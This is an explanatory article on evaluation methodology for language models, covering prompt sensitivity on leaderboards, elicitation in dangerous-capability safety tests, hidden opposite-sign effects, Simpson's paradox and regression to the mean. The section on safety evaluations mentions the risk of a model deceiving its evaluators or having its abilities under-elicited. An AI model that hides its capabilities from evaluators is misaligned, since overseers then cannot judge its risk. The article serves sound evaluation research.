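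The study covered six models and 11 tasks, including search, classification and clustering. For each task, language models wrote about 40 plausible instructions, averaging eight words, and the researchers checked that the instructions were coherent and relevant. Most models' published scores were above the median of their scores with these instructions, but some were far below it. The BGE models, a family of English embedding models, had published scores near the bottom of the range on three tasks, so the default prompt had put them at a disadvantage there.

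Kostiuk and Enevoldsen then recalculated the overall ranking, giving one model at a time its best instruction for each task and its rivals their worst. Every model could reach first place this way, including bge-small, which was last under the default prompts. They describe this as an upper limit because it requires one party to control every model's prompts, whereas a developer normally controls only those for its own model. When the rivals kept their default prompts instead, bge-large rose from fifth place to third.

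The second result is more realistic, and it is enough to make a leaderboard misleading. This can happen without dishonesty, because a developer may submit the prompt that worked best during development. But Kostiuk and Enevoldsen picked the best of about 40 prompts using the same data they ranked the models on, so some of the rise may be due to chance. The models were also small, with at most 0.6 billion parameters, and they don't write answers or reason in steps. The study is therefore better evidence of how developers can exploit prompt choice than of how much a language model's rank depends on prompting strategy.

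### Why safety evaluations aim for the best score

Tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, should usually measure the best score a model can reach. Suppose a model completes 10% of a set of attack tasks with a bare prompt and 60% with worked examples. An attacker who finds the second prompt will use it, so both the bare-prompt score and the average of 35% understate the risk. An unsuitable prompt makes a prompt-sensitive model look safer than it is in these tests, whereas on an ordinary leaderboard it makes the model look worse than it is.

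Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability, and under-elicitation means failing to do so. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK government's AI Security Institute says evaluators need to test models at the upper limit of their abilities because skilled or malicious users may find ways to unlock them. It cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as increasing training compute 5- to 20-fold would have. That estimate covers tools, repeated attempts and software that lets a model work through a task in stages, so it doesn't show the effect of changing the prompt alone.

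Researchers following the Institute's checklist establish a baseline, run a pilot study and try every prompting technique that might help, including chain-of-thought. They also report the techniques that failed, so that colleagues don't repeat them. The Institute also uses elicitation to estimate what different attackers could do, since attackers vary in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. A result that depends on a prompt only an expert could write is relevant to the risk from experts but is little evidence of what a novice could achieve.

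The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies the same idea. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the chapter requires companies that sign the Code to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. The methods must minimise under-elicitation and the risk that a model deceives its evaluators. They must also match the abilities of potential misusers and the way the company expects people to use the model. The listed examples include prompt engineering, fine-tuning, access to tools and changes to the amount of computation a model may use while answering.

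These requirements bind only the companies that sign. A company can also show by other means that it meets the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Those rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them was due to begin a year later.

The International Network's guidance is advisory and covers a wider range of purposes. It recommends marking every model's outputs by the same criteria but lets prompts differ between models when the aim is to find out what each can do. The Network says elicitation also matters when estimating ordinary performance, because a default setting may not reflect how people would use the model. It also warns against overfitting, or tuning a prompt so closely to particular items that the score exaggerates the model's ability. In the United States, NIST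 announced a draft of similar voluntary guidance in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026.

An evaluator can test only some of the possible prompts, so a model that stays below a danger threshold under every strategy tested might still exceed it under another. This evidence of safety is weaker for a prompt-sensitive model, because its score is already known to depend heavily on the prompt. If a model exceeds the threshold under even one strategy, and the result holds on new items, the evaluator has good evidence of the ability.

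## How can an average hide effects of opposite sign?

GPT-4.1's total score on GraphInstruct barely changes between zero-shot prompting (0.813) and few-shot chain-of-thought (0.811). But Wei and colleagues' results for each level show that its score falls by 0.115 on numerical tasks (L3) and rises by 0.072 on graph editing (L5). The total would therefore mislead someone who wanted the model for either task.

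A prompting strategy's effect can be positive for some models, items or strata (groups of items that share a property, such as GraphInstruct's six levels) and negative for others. Effects of opposite sign cancel when averaged, so the average can be close to zero even when every effect is large.

### The overall effect as a weighted sum

Suppose a benchmark has *K* strata, and stratum *k* has weight *w*ₖ, with the weights adding up to 1. If *e*ₖ is the strategy effect within stratum *k*, the overall strategy effect is:

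*E* = *w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + … + *w*_K*e*_K

When the score is plain accuracy, each stratum's weight is its share of the items. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, write a benchmark's overall score in this way. GraphInstruct instead uses weights that Wei and colleagues chose. For GPT-4.1 under few-shot chain-of-thought, the sum from L0 to L5 is:

(0.05 × 0.007) + (0.10 × 0.012) + (0.15 × 0.036) − (0.20 × 0.115) − (0.25 × 0.015) + (0.25 × 0.072) = −0.002

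The gains contribute 0.025 and the losses 0.027, which leaves almost nothing.

The formula holds only if both strategies have the same weights. In that case, the overall effect lies between the smallest and the largest stratum effect, so a strategy that helps in every stratum must also help overall. A strategy that helps overall may still hurt in some strata, because many different sets of stratum effects give the same total. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that a benchmark report therefore has to keep as much detail as later claims will need. A reader who has only the overall effect of −0.002 can't work out what the strategy would do on a different mix of tasks.

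### The weights can decide the sign

The next table shows the effects of the strategies at each level, averaged over the 11 models that Wei and colleagues tested under all four strategies. The last two rows combine the levels, first using the benchmark's own weights and then weighting every instruction equally.

| Level | Benchmark's weight | Share of instructions | Few-shot | Zero-shot chain-of-thought | Few-shot chain-of-thought |
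|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (format) | 5% | 12.5% | −0.016 | +0.007 | −0.025 |
| L1 (one constraint) | 10% | 25% | −0.024 | +0.008 | −0.016 |
| L2 (several constraints) | 15% | 25% | −0.034 | +0.038 | −0.018 |
| L3 (numerical properties) | 20% | 18.75% | +0.003 | +0.004 | −0.048 |
| L4 (real networks) | 25% | 12.5% | +0.069 | −0.007 | +0.049 |
| L5 (editing) | 25% | 6.25% | +0.003 | +0.037 | +0.045 |
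| **Overall, benchmark's weights** | | | **+0.010** | **+0.015** | **+0.008** |
| **Overall, instructions counted equally** | | | **−0.007** | **+0.015** | **−0.012** |

Wei and colleagues describe zero-shot chain-of-thought as the only strategy whose effect is non-negative at every level, but their table shows an effect of −0.007 at L4. The strategy is still the steadiest of the three, and its overall effect is the same with either set of weights.

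The other two strategies help or hurt depending on the weights. For few-shot prompting, the benchmark's weights give:

(0.05 × −0.016) + (0.10 × −0.024) + (0.15 × −0.034) + (0.20 × 0.003) + (0.25 × 0.069) + (0.25 × 0.003) = +0.010

Counting the 800 instructions equally gives:

[(100 × −0.016) + (200 × −0.024) + (200 × −0.034) + (150 × 0.003) + (100 × 0.069) + (50 × 0.003)] / 800 = −0.007

The sign changes mainly because of L4, the only level where few-shot prompting helps much. L4 has 25% of the weight in the first sum and 12.5% in the second. If the other levels are weighted in proportion to their number of instructions, few-shot prompting has a positive overall effect whenever L4 has more than about 21% of the weight.

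Neither set of weights is the correct one. Wei and colleagues gave the higher levels more weight because they regard the lower ones as prerequisites and the higher ones as better at telling models apart, so one L5 instruction counts ten times as much as one L1 instruction. Counting instructions equally also reflects their choices, since they decided how many to write for each level. A user's own mix of tasks is a better guide to choosing a prompt. Someone who wants graphs that imitate social networks should include examples, while someone who needs graphs that meet several constraints would usually do better with zero-shot chain-of-thought.

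In most benchmarks, the weight of each subject in the average depends on which questions the compilers happened to collect, rather than on a deliberate choice. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) sorted the questions of 54 benchmarks by subject and found very different mixes in benchmarks with similar aims. Humanities and social science make up 25.5% of the questions in Chatbot Arena, a general-purpose leaderboard, but more than half of those in MMLU.

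The same study shows how an overall score can hide differences between models. It compared pairs of open models whose overall English scores were within five points of each other. The median gap between the two models' overall scores was 1.24 points, but within subject categories they typically differed by 4.7 points in one direction or the other. The second figure ignores the sign of each difference, so sampling error inflates it somewhat. Among all pairs of models, 29.5% changed order between science questions and questions on art and sport.

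Changing the mix of questions doesn't always change the average much. Uzunoğlu and colleagues grouped questions that a model treated similarly, then removed some from the over-represented groups. Accuracy often changed significantly on PubMedQA, which has biomedical research questions, but stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, which has yes-or-no reading questions. The mix strongly affects an average only when scores, or strategy effects, differ widely between groups of questions.

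### Opposite effects within a single level

Splitting the results by level still leaves some effects of opposite sign hidden, because each figure in the table is an average over 11 models. Wei and colleagues also counted how many models each strategy helped or hurt at each level, ignoring changes of 0.005 or less. In the table below, "6 / 5" means the strategy helped six models and hurt five. Where the numbers add up to less than 11, the remaining models' scores hardly changed.

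| Level | Few-shot | Zero-shot chain-of-thought | Few-shot chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 2 / 7 | 4 / 0 | 1 / 8 |
| L1 | 1 / 7 | 6 / 0 | 2 / 6 |
| L2 | 3 / 6 | 9 / 1 | 6 / 5 |
| L3 | 5 / 3 | 7 / 4 | 3 / 7 |
| L4 | 11 / 0 | 5 / 6 | 8 / 2 |
| L5 | 6 / 3 | 10 / 1 | 9 / 2 |

In 15 of the 18 cells, the strategy helped at least one model and hurt at least one other. The clearest exception is few-shot prompting at L4, which helped all 11 models by 0.018 to 0.100.

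Few-shot chain-of-thought at L2 has a negative average effect (−0.018) but a positive median effect (+0.006), and it helped more models than it hurt. GPT-4o-mini lost 0.134 and GPT-3.5 lost 0.096, while no other model changed by more than 0.042. Unreadable outputs may explain much of these two losses, since both models had more parse failures under this strategy.

The same two models account for most of the loss from ordinary few-shot prompting at L2. The other nine lost an average of only 0.005. Wei and colleagues suggest that models copy the structure of the example graphs at L2 instead of meeting the new constraints, whereas at L4 they learn from the examples what a real network looks like. The L4 result fits this explanation well, but at L2 any such copying seriously harmed only two models.

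These two models also affect the overall sign. Without them, both few-shot strategies have an overall effect within 0.001 of zero when instructions count equally, instead of −0.007 and −0.012. With the benchmark's weights, the effects grow to about +0.015 and +0.020. An average over models depends on which models the researchers included, just as an average over levels depends on the weights.

### Opposite effects on single items

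A strategy can also help on some items and hurt on others within one stratum. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2026) tested this with syllogisms, arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises. The models had to judge whether the conclusion followed from the premises, regardless of its truth. For example, "cars have engines" is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises that everything with an engine needs oil and that cars need oil.

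Fourteen models judged 160 syllogisms at three temperature settings, which makes 6,720 judgements per strategy. The few-shot prompt had four examples and the one-shot prompt had one. The table compares each strategy with zero-shot on the same judgements.

| Strategy | Only zero-shot correct | Only this strategy correct | Strategy effect (points) | Judgements that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 317 | 284 | −0.5 | 8.9% |
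| Few-shot | 786 | 546 | −3.6 | 19.8% |
| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | 389 | 374 | −0.2 | 11.4% |

If *b* is the number of judgements that only zero-shot got right, *c* the number that only the other strategy got right, and *N* the total, then:

strategy effect = (*c* − *b*) / *N*

share of judgements that changed = (*c* + *b*) / *N*

The average score reflects only the difference between the number of judgements that become correct and the number that become incorrect. Zero-shot chain-of-thought made 374 incorrect judgements correct and 389 correct judgements incorrect, so the score fell by 0.2 points even though 763 judgements had changed.

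Poddar and colleagues label this result "No redistribution" because McNemar's test found no significant difference (*p* = 0.61). They misread the test, which checks whether *b* and *c* are equal, not whether answers changed. Even 3,000 changes in each direction would give a non-significant result. For few-shot prompting, the difference was highly significant (*p* < 0.0001), which is evidence of a net loss. However, the test treats the 6,720 judgements as independent, although they come from 40 basic syllogisms in four versions each. A comparison of average scores gave weaker evidence of a loss (*p* = 0.0495 after correction).

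Some of these changes would probably have happened without a new strategy. Poddar and colleagues took a majority vote over several answers at the two higher temperatures, which reduces random variation but doesn't remove it. They report no comparison between two zero-shot runs, so the number of changes due to chance is unknown. The zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt also told models to respond with exactly one word, which may have kept some models from writing out any reasoning.

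#### Separating real changes from chance

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, measured item-level changes more carefully. They put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words before each question, which shouldn't affect the answer. Each model answered every question 20 times without the added text and 20 times with it, using ten different blocks of words. For each question, Zhang and colleagues subtracted the first success rate from the second. They then calculated three averages:

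- the average change, which lets gains and losses cancel;
- instability, the average size of the change regardless of its sign;
- worst-tail degradation, the average loss on the tenth of the questions that the added text harmed most.

Chance alone makes instability positive. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, with or without the added text, two sets of 20 answers will still differ in accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average. Zhang and colleagues estimated this chance difference by drawing both sets from the answers without added text, then subtracted it from the measured values. For instability, this correction is more likely to understate the real changes than to exaggerate them, because random error sometimes hides a real change as well as creating a false one.

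The table gives results for five of their eight models on MMLU-Pro, in percentage points except for the first column of scores.

| Model | Accuracy without added text (%) | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 (non-reasoning) | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
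| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-4.1's overall accuracy didn't change, but its success rate fell by an average of nearly 20 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. Gains on other questions offset these losses. Across the models, the most improved tenth and the most degraded tenth of questions together accounted for 88% of the movement in success rates.

Every prompting strategy other than zero-shot adds text to the prompt, and even ten tokens of made-up words caused some instability. So when worked examples change a model's answer to a question, the content of the examples may not be the reason. An evaluator could check by comparing their effect with that of irrelevant text of the same length.

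The questions that changed were different for each model. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' changes averaged 0.00, and their lists of most-harmed questions overlapped only slightly more than by chance. Grouping questions by subject or difficulty is therefore unlikely to separate gains from losses for models in general.

The changes weren't purely random, though. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 other kinds of irrelevant text, such as web pages, many of the same MMLU-Pro questions changed in the same direction (the average correlation was 0.37). Questions that a model already answered inconsistently tended to change more, but the inconsistency didn't predict whether the model would do better or worse on them.

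Chain-of-thought prompting made GPT-4.1 more consistent from one prompt to another. On MMLU-Pro, its instability fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4. Instability fell less on SimpleQA, from 3.1 to 1.7, possibly because reasoning helps a model less with recalling a fact than with correcting a calculation. The strategy effect doesn't measure this kind of improvement.

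### Cancellation is different from Simpson's paradox

Researchers sometimes use "Simpson's paradox" for any effect that appears only after they split the results. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) applies the term to a study of whether training a model to reduce one kind of bias makes other kinds worse. The overall results showed no such harm, but the results for ambiguous contexts showed significant harm, for example on questions about disability. If each context had the same weight before and after the training, opposite effects in other contexts cancelled out this harm in the average, as happened in GraphInstruct.

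In the strict sense, Simpson's paradox occurs when one option is better in every stratum but worse overall. This can happen only if the strata are weighted differently for the two options, because with the same weights the overall difference is an average of differences that all favour the same option.

Two hypothetical models, A and B, are tested on a benchmark with 100 easy and 100 hard items. B times out on 60 of the easy items, and the harness drops them from B's results.

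| Model | Easy items | Hard items | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 of 100 (90%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| B | 37 of 40 (92.5%) | 32 of 100 (32%) | 69 of 140 (49%) |

B scores higher than A on both easy and hard items, but its overall average is 11 points lower because easy items make up half of A's average and only 29% of B's. With equal weights for easy and hard items, B would score 62% and A 60%.

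Whether equal weights are fair to A depends on why B's items timed out. If the server failed at random, B's 40 remaining easy items are a fair sample and reweighting is reasonable. If B ran out of time because it reasoned for too long, the evaluator should probably count the missing answers as wrong. B then scores 37% on easy items and 34.5% overall, and the paradox disappears because B is no longer better on both kinds of item. The 40 easy items that B finished may also have been the easiest, in which case 92.5% overstates its ability.

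Plain accuracy over a fixed set of items avoids the problem. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies a related mismatch between overall scores and averages over single items, and shows that accuracy is free of it because every item adds exactly one to the denominator. Precision, the share of a model's positive answers that are correct, doesn't have this property. A new prompting strategy can change how many positive answers a model gives in each stratum, and so change the strata's weights, even when the items stay the same. Accuracy computed only on readable replies has the same weakness.

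Simpson's paradox doesn't explain the GraphInstruct results, because every strategy's average gave the strata practically the same weights. Wei and colleagues kept unreadable outputs in the averages, with low scores, and lost only 74 of 180,000 outputs to timeouts. Common weights resolve Simpson's paradox, but effects of opposite sign stay hidden until someone reports the strata separately.

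## How can splitting results by difficulty mislead?

Evaluators often split a benchmark into easy and hard items to look for opposite effects that an average would hide. This can reveal that a prompting strategy helps only on hard items, but it can also make a strategy that does nothing appear to help only on those items, especially if the evaluator sorts the items by the tested model's own answers.

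### What makes an item hard?

Researchers define difficulty in four main ways.

| Basis for sorting | A "hard" item is one that… | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human label | an expert considers difficult | People and models can find different things hard |
| Structural count | takes many solution steps | One step can be much harder than another |
| The tested model's success rate | this model usually gets wrong | Chance errors affect both the sorting and the result |
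| Other models' success rates | other models usually get wrong | Models differ in what they find hard |

Pall labelled the 406 questions on Indian financial regulation by the number of reasoning steps they require. The 160 easy questions need a single step, the 182 medium ones need several clauses or a calculation, and the 64 hard ones draw on several regulations or complex arithmetic. Accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three of the twelve models, which Pall treats as evidence about the labels rather than the models. Three scores in random order fall steadily one time in six, so even meaningless labels would produce this pattern for about two models in twelve.

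The type of task predicted accuracy better. The models averaged 91.5% on spotting contradictions between rules and 67.2% on numerical questions, and they largely agreed on the order of the four task types. Factors other than difficulty also affect these scores. The correct answer to 53 of the 62 contradiction questions is "no", so a model that always answered "no" would score 85.5%. Strict text matching also rejected some correct numerical answers because of their format.

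GraphInstruct's levels aren't ordered by difficulty either. The gap between Wei and colleagues' strongest and weakest groups of models is 0.219 at L2 but 0.106 at L5. So when a strategy helps at one level and hurts at another, its effect depends on the kind of task, which may have little to do with difficulty.

Models are not very good at judging difficulty. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, asked 38 models to rate 60 graduate economics problems from 1 to 10 without solving them. The correlation between a model's rating and its accuracy was only −0.185. Accuracy was about 67% on each of the two quarters of problems rated easiest, 59% on the third and 38% on the quarter rated hardest. The models could identify the hardest problems but could barely distinguish among the rest.

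Success rates measure difficulty for models more directly, but they rarely spread items evenly from easy to hard. In *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (2026), a benchmark about a traditional Chinese form of fortune-telling, all six models got the same 45% of the questions right, and none got another 8% right. Splitting the questions into three equal groups by difficulty would mean dividing that 45% arbitrarily, because those questions all have the same success rate.

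A group of items that models usually fail can also include items with a wrong answer key. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) addresses this with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. It uses many models' answers to estimate two properties of each item:

P(correct) = 1 / [1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))]

Here *θ* is the model's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty. The discrimination, *a*, is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Many of the items with low discrimination were mislabelled, so estimating *a* as well as *b* helps separate hard items from faulty ones.

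### Regression to the mean

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 1,000 items correctly. An evaluator runs the benchmark once, calls the items it got wrong "hard" and the items it got right "easy", and then runs it again without changing anything. The expected results are:

| Group | Items | First run | Second run | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hard" | 500 | 0% | 50% | +50 points |
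| "Easy" | 500 | 100% | 50% | −50 points |
| All | 1,000 | 50% | 50% | 0 |

All the items are equally difficult, so their results differed in the first run only by luck, which didn't carry over to the second run. Items picked for an extreme first result tend to give a less extreme second one, an effect called regression to the mean.

The shift is smaller when items really do differ. If the model has an 80% chance on half of the items and a 20% chance on the other half, the "hard" group rises from 0% to 32% and the "easy" group falls from 100% to 68%. For right-or-wrong scores like these, the rule is:

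expected second score = average + *r* × (first score − average)

where *r* is the correlation between the two runs across items. It is 0 in the first example and 0.36 in the second. It would be 1 for a model that got exactly the same items right every time, and then nothing would shift.

Suppose a single zero-shot run both sorts items into "easy" (answered correctly) and "hard" (answered incorrectly) and serves as the baseline for a new prompting strategy. The baseline score is then 100% on easy items and 0% on hard ones, so any strategy that changes which items the model gets right will seem to help on hard items, hurt on easy ones, or both. Even a strategy that raised the chance of success from 50% to 55% on every item would appear to lower the score on easy items by 45 points, from 100% to 55%.

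### The pattern in real data

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) found a similar pattern when comparing model versions rather than prompts. Two versions of a small Llama model each answered 2,000 MMLU-Pro items ten times. Overall accuracy rose from 37.0% with Llama 3 to 38.6% with Llama 3.1. Cacioli counted a change in an item's score as reliable if random variation between answers was unlikely to explain it, which here meant a change of at least two correct answers out of ten in either direction. The last row of the table is calculated from the published totals.

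| Item's score with Llama 3 | Items analysed | Reliably improved | Reliably declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 454 | 163 | 0 |
| 80–100% | 187 | 0 | 105 |
| In between | 311 | 158 | 165 |

Low-scoring items have little room to decline and high-scoring items have little room to improve, so these results don't show that the new version is better at hard questions and worse at easy ones. A reliable change requires gaining or losing at least two correct answers, so among the low-scoring items, only those with exactly two correct answers could have declined reliably.

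Cacioli also left out 1,048 items that scored 0% or 100% with both versions. With Llama 3, 1,430 items scored 0% or 100%, so 382 of the 952 remaining items started at one of those scores and were in the analysis only because their scores had changed. Those scores could move in only one direction, up from 0% or down from 100%.

Chance variation between answers explains only a small part of the pattern, because ten answers per item made the scores quite repeatable (a reliability of 0.97). Most of the large changes are probably real differences between the versions. But sorting by the old version's scores determines which changes appear in each group. If Cacioli had sorted by Llama 3.1's scores instead, the lowest-scoring items would have shown declines and almost no improvements.

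Cacioli argues that regression doesn't fully explain the results, because regression alone would have affected the same subjects in both model families. Llama 3.1 declined in physics and improved in law, psychology and economics, while a newer Qwen model declined in law and improved in the other three subjects.

The conclusion holds, though not quite for that reason. If the versions were equally good at a subject, swapping their labels would change nothing, so gains and losses should be about equal in number whatever the starting scores. In physics, Llama had about two gains for every three losses. Regression to the mean can't produce that imbalance, because Cacioli didn't choose the physics items by their first scores. The differences between subjects were also larger than chance would explain in both families (*p* < 0.001).

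As a second check, Cacioli shuffled the version labels 1,000 times to see how many reliable changes would appear by chance. Llama's 321 improvements and 270 declines both exceeded 229, the 95th percentile of its shuffled counts. Qwen's 306 improvements barely exceeded its 95th percentile of 299, and its 254 declines fell below it.

### Floors and ceilings

No prompt can lower the score on an item the model never solves (the floor) or raise it on an item the model always solves (the ceiling). On a multiple-choice benchmark with four options, guessing puts the practical floor near 25%, so a harmful strategy can lower scores less on hard items than on easier ones.

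Akimitsu's main experiment shows how a floor at zero complicates a comparison. Adding an irrelevant passage to the economics problems lowered accuracy by 17.6 points in the quarter that models rated easiest, but by only 6.1 points in the quarter they rated hardest. Akimitsu points out that accuracy in the hardest quarter was 38% without the passage, well above zero, but that average can include many problems at exactly zero. Accuracy could not fall for pairs of a model and a problem that had no correct answer in ten attempts without the passage, and these made up 42% of pairs in the hardest quarter, compared with 14% in the easiest.

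When Akimitsu excluded them, the link between rated difficulty and damage weakened. Each extra point of rated difficulty went with 1.35 points less damage, down from 1.78. The figure fell to 0.90 among pairs that the model solved at least half the time without the passage. Floor effects therefore seem to explain part of the pattern.

The exclusions also raised the average damage from 12.6 points to 17.1 and then 21.4. Some of that increase may be regression to the mean, because Akimitsu selected pairs that did well without the passage and then used those same answers as the baseline.

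### The choice of scale

Floors and ceilings limit how far a score can move, and the scale determines how large a movement looks. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Suppose a strategy multiplies the odds by 1.5 on every item:

| Success rate before | Odds before | Odds after | Success rate after | Gain (points) | Increase in correct answers | Reduction in errors |
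|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.17 | 14.3% | 4.3 | 43% | 5% |
| 50% | 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 10 | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | 9 | 13.5 | 93.1% | 3.1 | 3% | 31% |

The strategy adds the most percentage points of accuracy on items of medium difficulty. The relative increase in correct answers is largest on hard items, and the relative reduction in errors is largest on easy ones. The odds of a correct answer rise by the same factor at every difficulty level. All four descriptions are correct, so "the strategy helps more on hard items" means little unless the scale is specified.

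Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare groups of patients at different levels of risk. White and Elbourne (2005), in *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data*, describe a trial of ultrasound scans for infants with suspected hip problems. The scans reduced the share of infants treated from 97% to 68% when suspicion was strong, and from 32% to 28% when it was moderate. The effects in the two groups differed significantly when measured in percentage points or as odds ratios (*p* < 0.001 for both), but not as risk ratios (*p* = 0.14). White and Elbourne recommend choosing the scale of measurement before seeing the data.

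The same check shows that the choice of scale doesn't explain Akimitsu's results. In the easiest quarter of problems, the irrelevant passage removed about 26% of correct answers and cut the odds of a correct answer by about 50%. In the hardest quarter, it removed about 16% of correct answers and cut the odds by about 25%. The damage is greater by all three measures on the problems rated easy.

Changing the scale can create or remove a difference in the size of two effects, but it can't reverse the sign of an effect on a given item, because the odds rise whenever the chance of success rises. It can, however, reverse the sign of an average over several items. Suppose a strategy raises one item from 50% to 60% and lowers another from 99% to 90%. The average change is +0.5 points, but the average change in the logarithm of the odds is about −1.0, because that scale gives much more weight to changes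 near 100%. An evaluator can avoid this conflict by averaging the success rates before converting to odds.

### Sorting items without using the result

Evaluators can prevent regression to the mean by assigning difficulty labels before they run any model, so that chance errors in the results can't affect how questions are grouped. But these labels may not match how hard the questions are for models, as in Pall's study, so a split may show no pattern only because the labels were poor.

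The evaluator can still sort items by the tested model's own success rate by using one zero-shot run to sort them and a second as the baseline. In the example with 1,000 equally difficult items, both halves start at 50%, and a strategy that adds 5 points shows a 5-point gain in each.

The second run must be able to give different answers from the first. At a temperature of zero, a model may repeat the same lucky guesses, which a new strategy would then change. Sorting questions by difficulty with a differently worded zero-shot prompt should reduce this problem.

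Using several answers per item also makes the sorting more accurate. When Cacioli compared the Llama versions using a single answer to each item at temperature zero, the comparison missed 42% of the items that had changed reliably over ten answers, and 25% of the changes it found were not reliable.

Measuring difficulty with other models' scores avoids the extra run. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, tested whether four models would abandon a correct answer when told, for example, that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. For each model, they measured an item's difficulty by how many of the other three had answered it correctly without such a cue. An item was easy if all three were right, hard if none were, and medium otherwise. A lucky answer from the tested model therefore couldn't move an item into the easy group.

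The difficulty measure is coarse, since the correlation between two models' results on the same items was only 0.40 to 0.52. It also doesn't remove every selection effect. On the English questions, models switched to the suggested wrong answer 6.6% of the time on easy items and 27.8% on hard ones (95% interval 13.9% to 41.7%). But Ravikiran and Vohra counted only items that the model had first answered correctly. On hard items, more of those first answers were probably lucky guesses, which a model might switch from more often.

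Restricting an analysis to correct answers can distort other measures too. In *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, Pan and Pan (2026) edited steps in models' written reasoning and checked whether the final answers changed to match. For one model, the rate of matching changes was 7.4 points higher among correctly answered problems than among all problems. Differences in the number of operations, a rough measure of difficulty, accounted for 43% of that gap.

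Splitting results by difficulty can mislead when the tested models' own scores define the hard items. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for second-language teaching, has a hard subset of the 267 tasks, out of 1,000, on which the top three models all scored below 80%. Those three models' scores on the subset are low partly because of bad luck, whereas the other six models' scores weren't used to choose the tasks. The subset therefore probably understates the leaders' advantage.

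Economists have studied a closely related bias in experiments on people. Some researchers use the control group to predict how each participant in a programme would do without it, then compare the programme's effect on participants with low and high predictions. Abadie, Chingos and West (2018), in *Endogenous Stratification in Randomized Experiments*, showed that this method can give substantially biased estimates, because each control participant's own result influences their prediction. According to a World Bank blog post on the paper, the bias can be large even with about 1,000 participants. The remedies resemble those for benchmarks. Researchers can leave each participant's own result out of the prediction, or make the predictions with one part of the sample and measure the effect in the other.

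### Testing whether the sign really changes

Even with well-chosen groups, a strategy may appear to help in one and hurt in another by chance. Gail and Simon published a test for this in 1985, for medical treatments that might help some patients and harm others. It compares the data with the nearest pattern in which no two effects have opposite signs:

1. Calculate the strategy effect in each group and its standard error. If both strategies used the same items, base the standard error on the differences between them item by item.
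2. Divide each effect by its standard error and square the result.
3. Add up the squares for the positive effects, and separately for the negative effects.
4. Take the smaller sum, *Q*. If it is large, the data contain strong evidence of both benefit and harm.

With *K* groups, the formula in SAS's *The FREQ Procedure* gives the *p*-value as:

*p* = Σ P(χ²ₕ > *Q*) × B(*h*), summed over *h* = 1 to *K* − 1

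Here χ²ₕ is a chi-squared variable with *h* degrees of freedom, and B(*h*) is the probability of *h* heads in *K* − 1 tosses of a fair coin. The formula describes the case most likely to cause a false alarm, in which one group has a very large effect and the others have none. Each of the other groups then has an even chance of appearing to show an effect in the opposite direction.

Held's *Test for qualitative interaction by Gail and Simon* gives an example with four groups, whose effects are +16.3, −11.4, −4.7 and −15.1 points. When each effect is divided by its standard error and squared, the results add up to 4.3 for the positive effect and 10.9 for the negative ones. *Q* is the smaller sum, 4.3, which gives a *p* of about 0.088, so the evidence for a change of sign doesn't meet the usual 0.05 threshold.

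*Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions with Applications to Precision Medicine* (Hudson and Shojaie, 2020) explains that, with two groups, the test for a change of sign finds one only if the effects point in opposite directions and each is statistically significant. Suppose a strategy raises scores by 6 points on hard items and lowers them by 3 points on easy ones, both with a standard error of 2 points. The 9-point difference between the groups is highly significant (*p* ≈ 0.001), but the evidence that the sign changes is weaker (*p* ≈ 0.067), because the loss on easy items could be due to chance. An evaluator could say that the strategy works better on hard items than on easy ones, but not yet that it lowers scores on easy ones.

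A non-significant result doesn't show that the sign stays the same. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* describes the test as biased and not very powerful. It can be especially weak when there are many groups and only a few go against the rest. Zhao, Small and Su (2017), in *Multiple testing when many p-values are uniformly conservative*, developed an alternative that sets aside the groups with clear results in the other direction and adjusts the remaining *p*-values for that selection. In their example, 2 of 100 groups show strong evidence of an effect in one direction, and the other 98 point firmly the other way. A standard correction for 100 comparisons gives a *p*-value of 0.1 for the two groups, while their method gives 0.004. Applied in the same way to the four groups in Held's example, their method lowers the *p*-value from 0.088 to about 0.039, below the 0.05 threshold.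 The choice of test can change the conclusion, which is a good reason to make it in advance.

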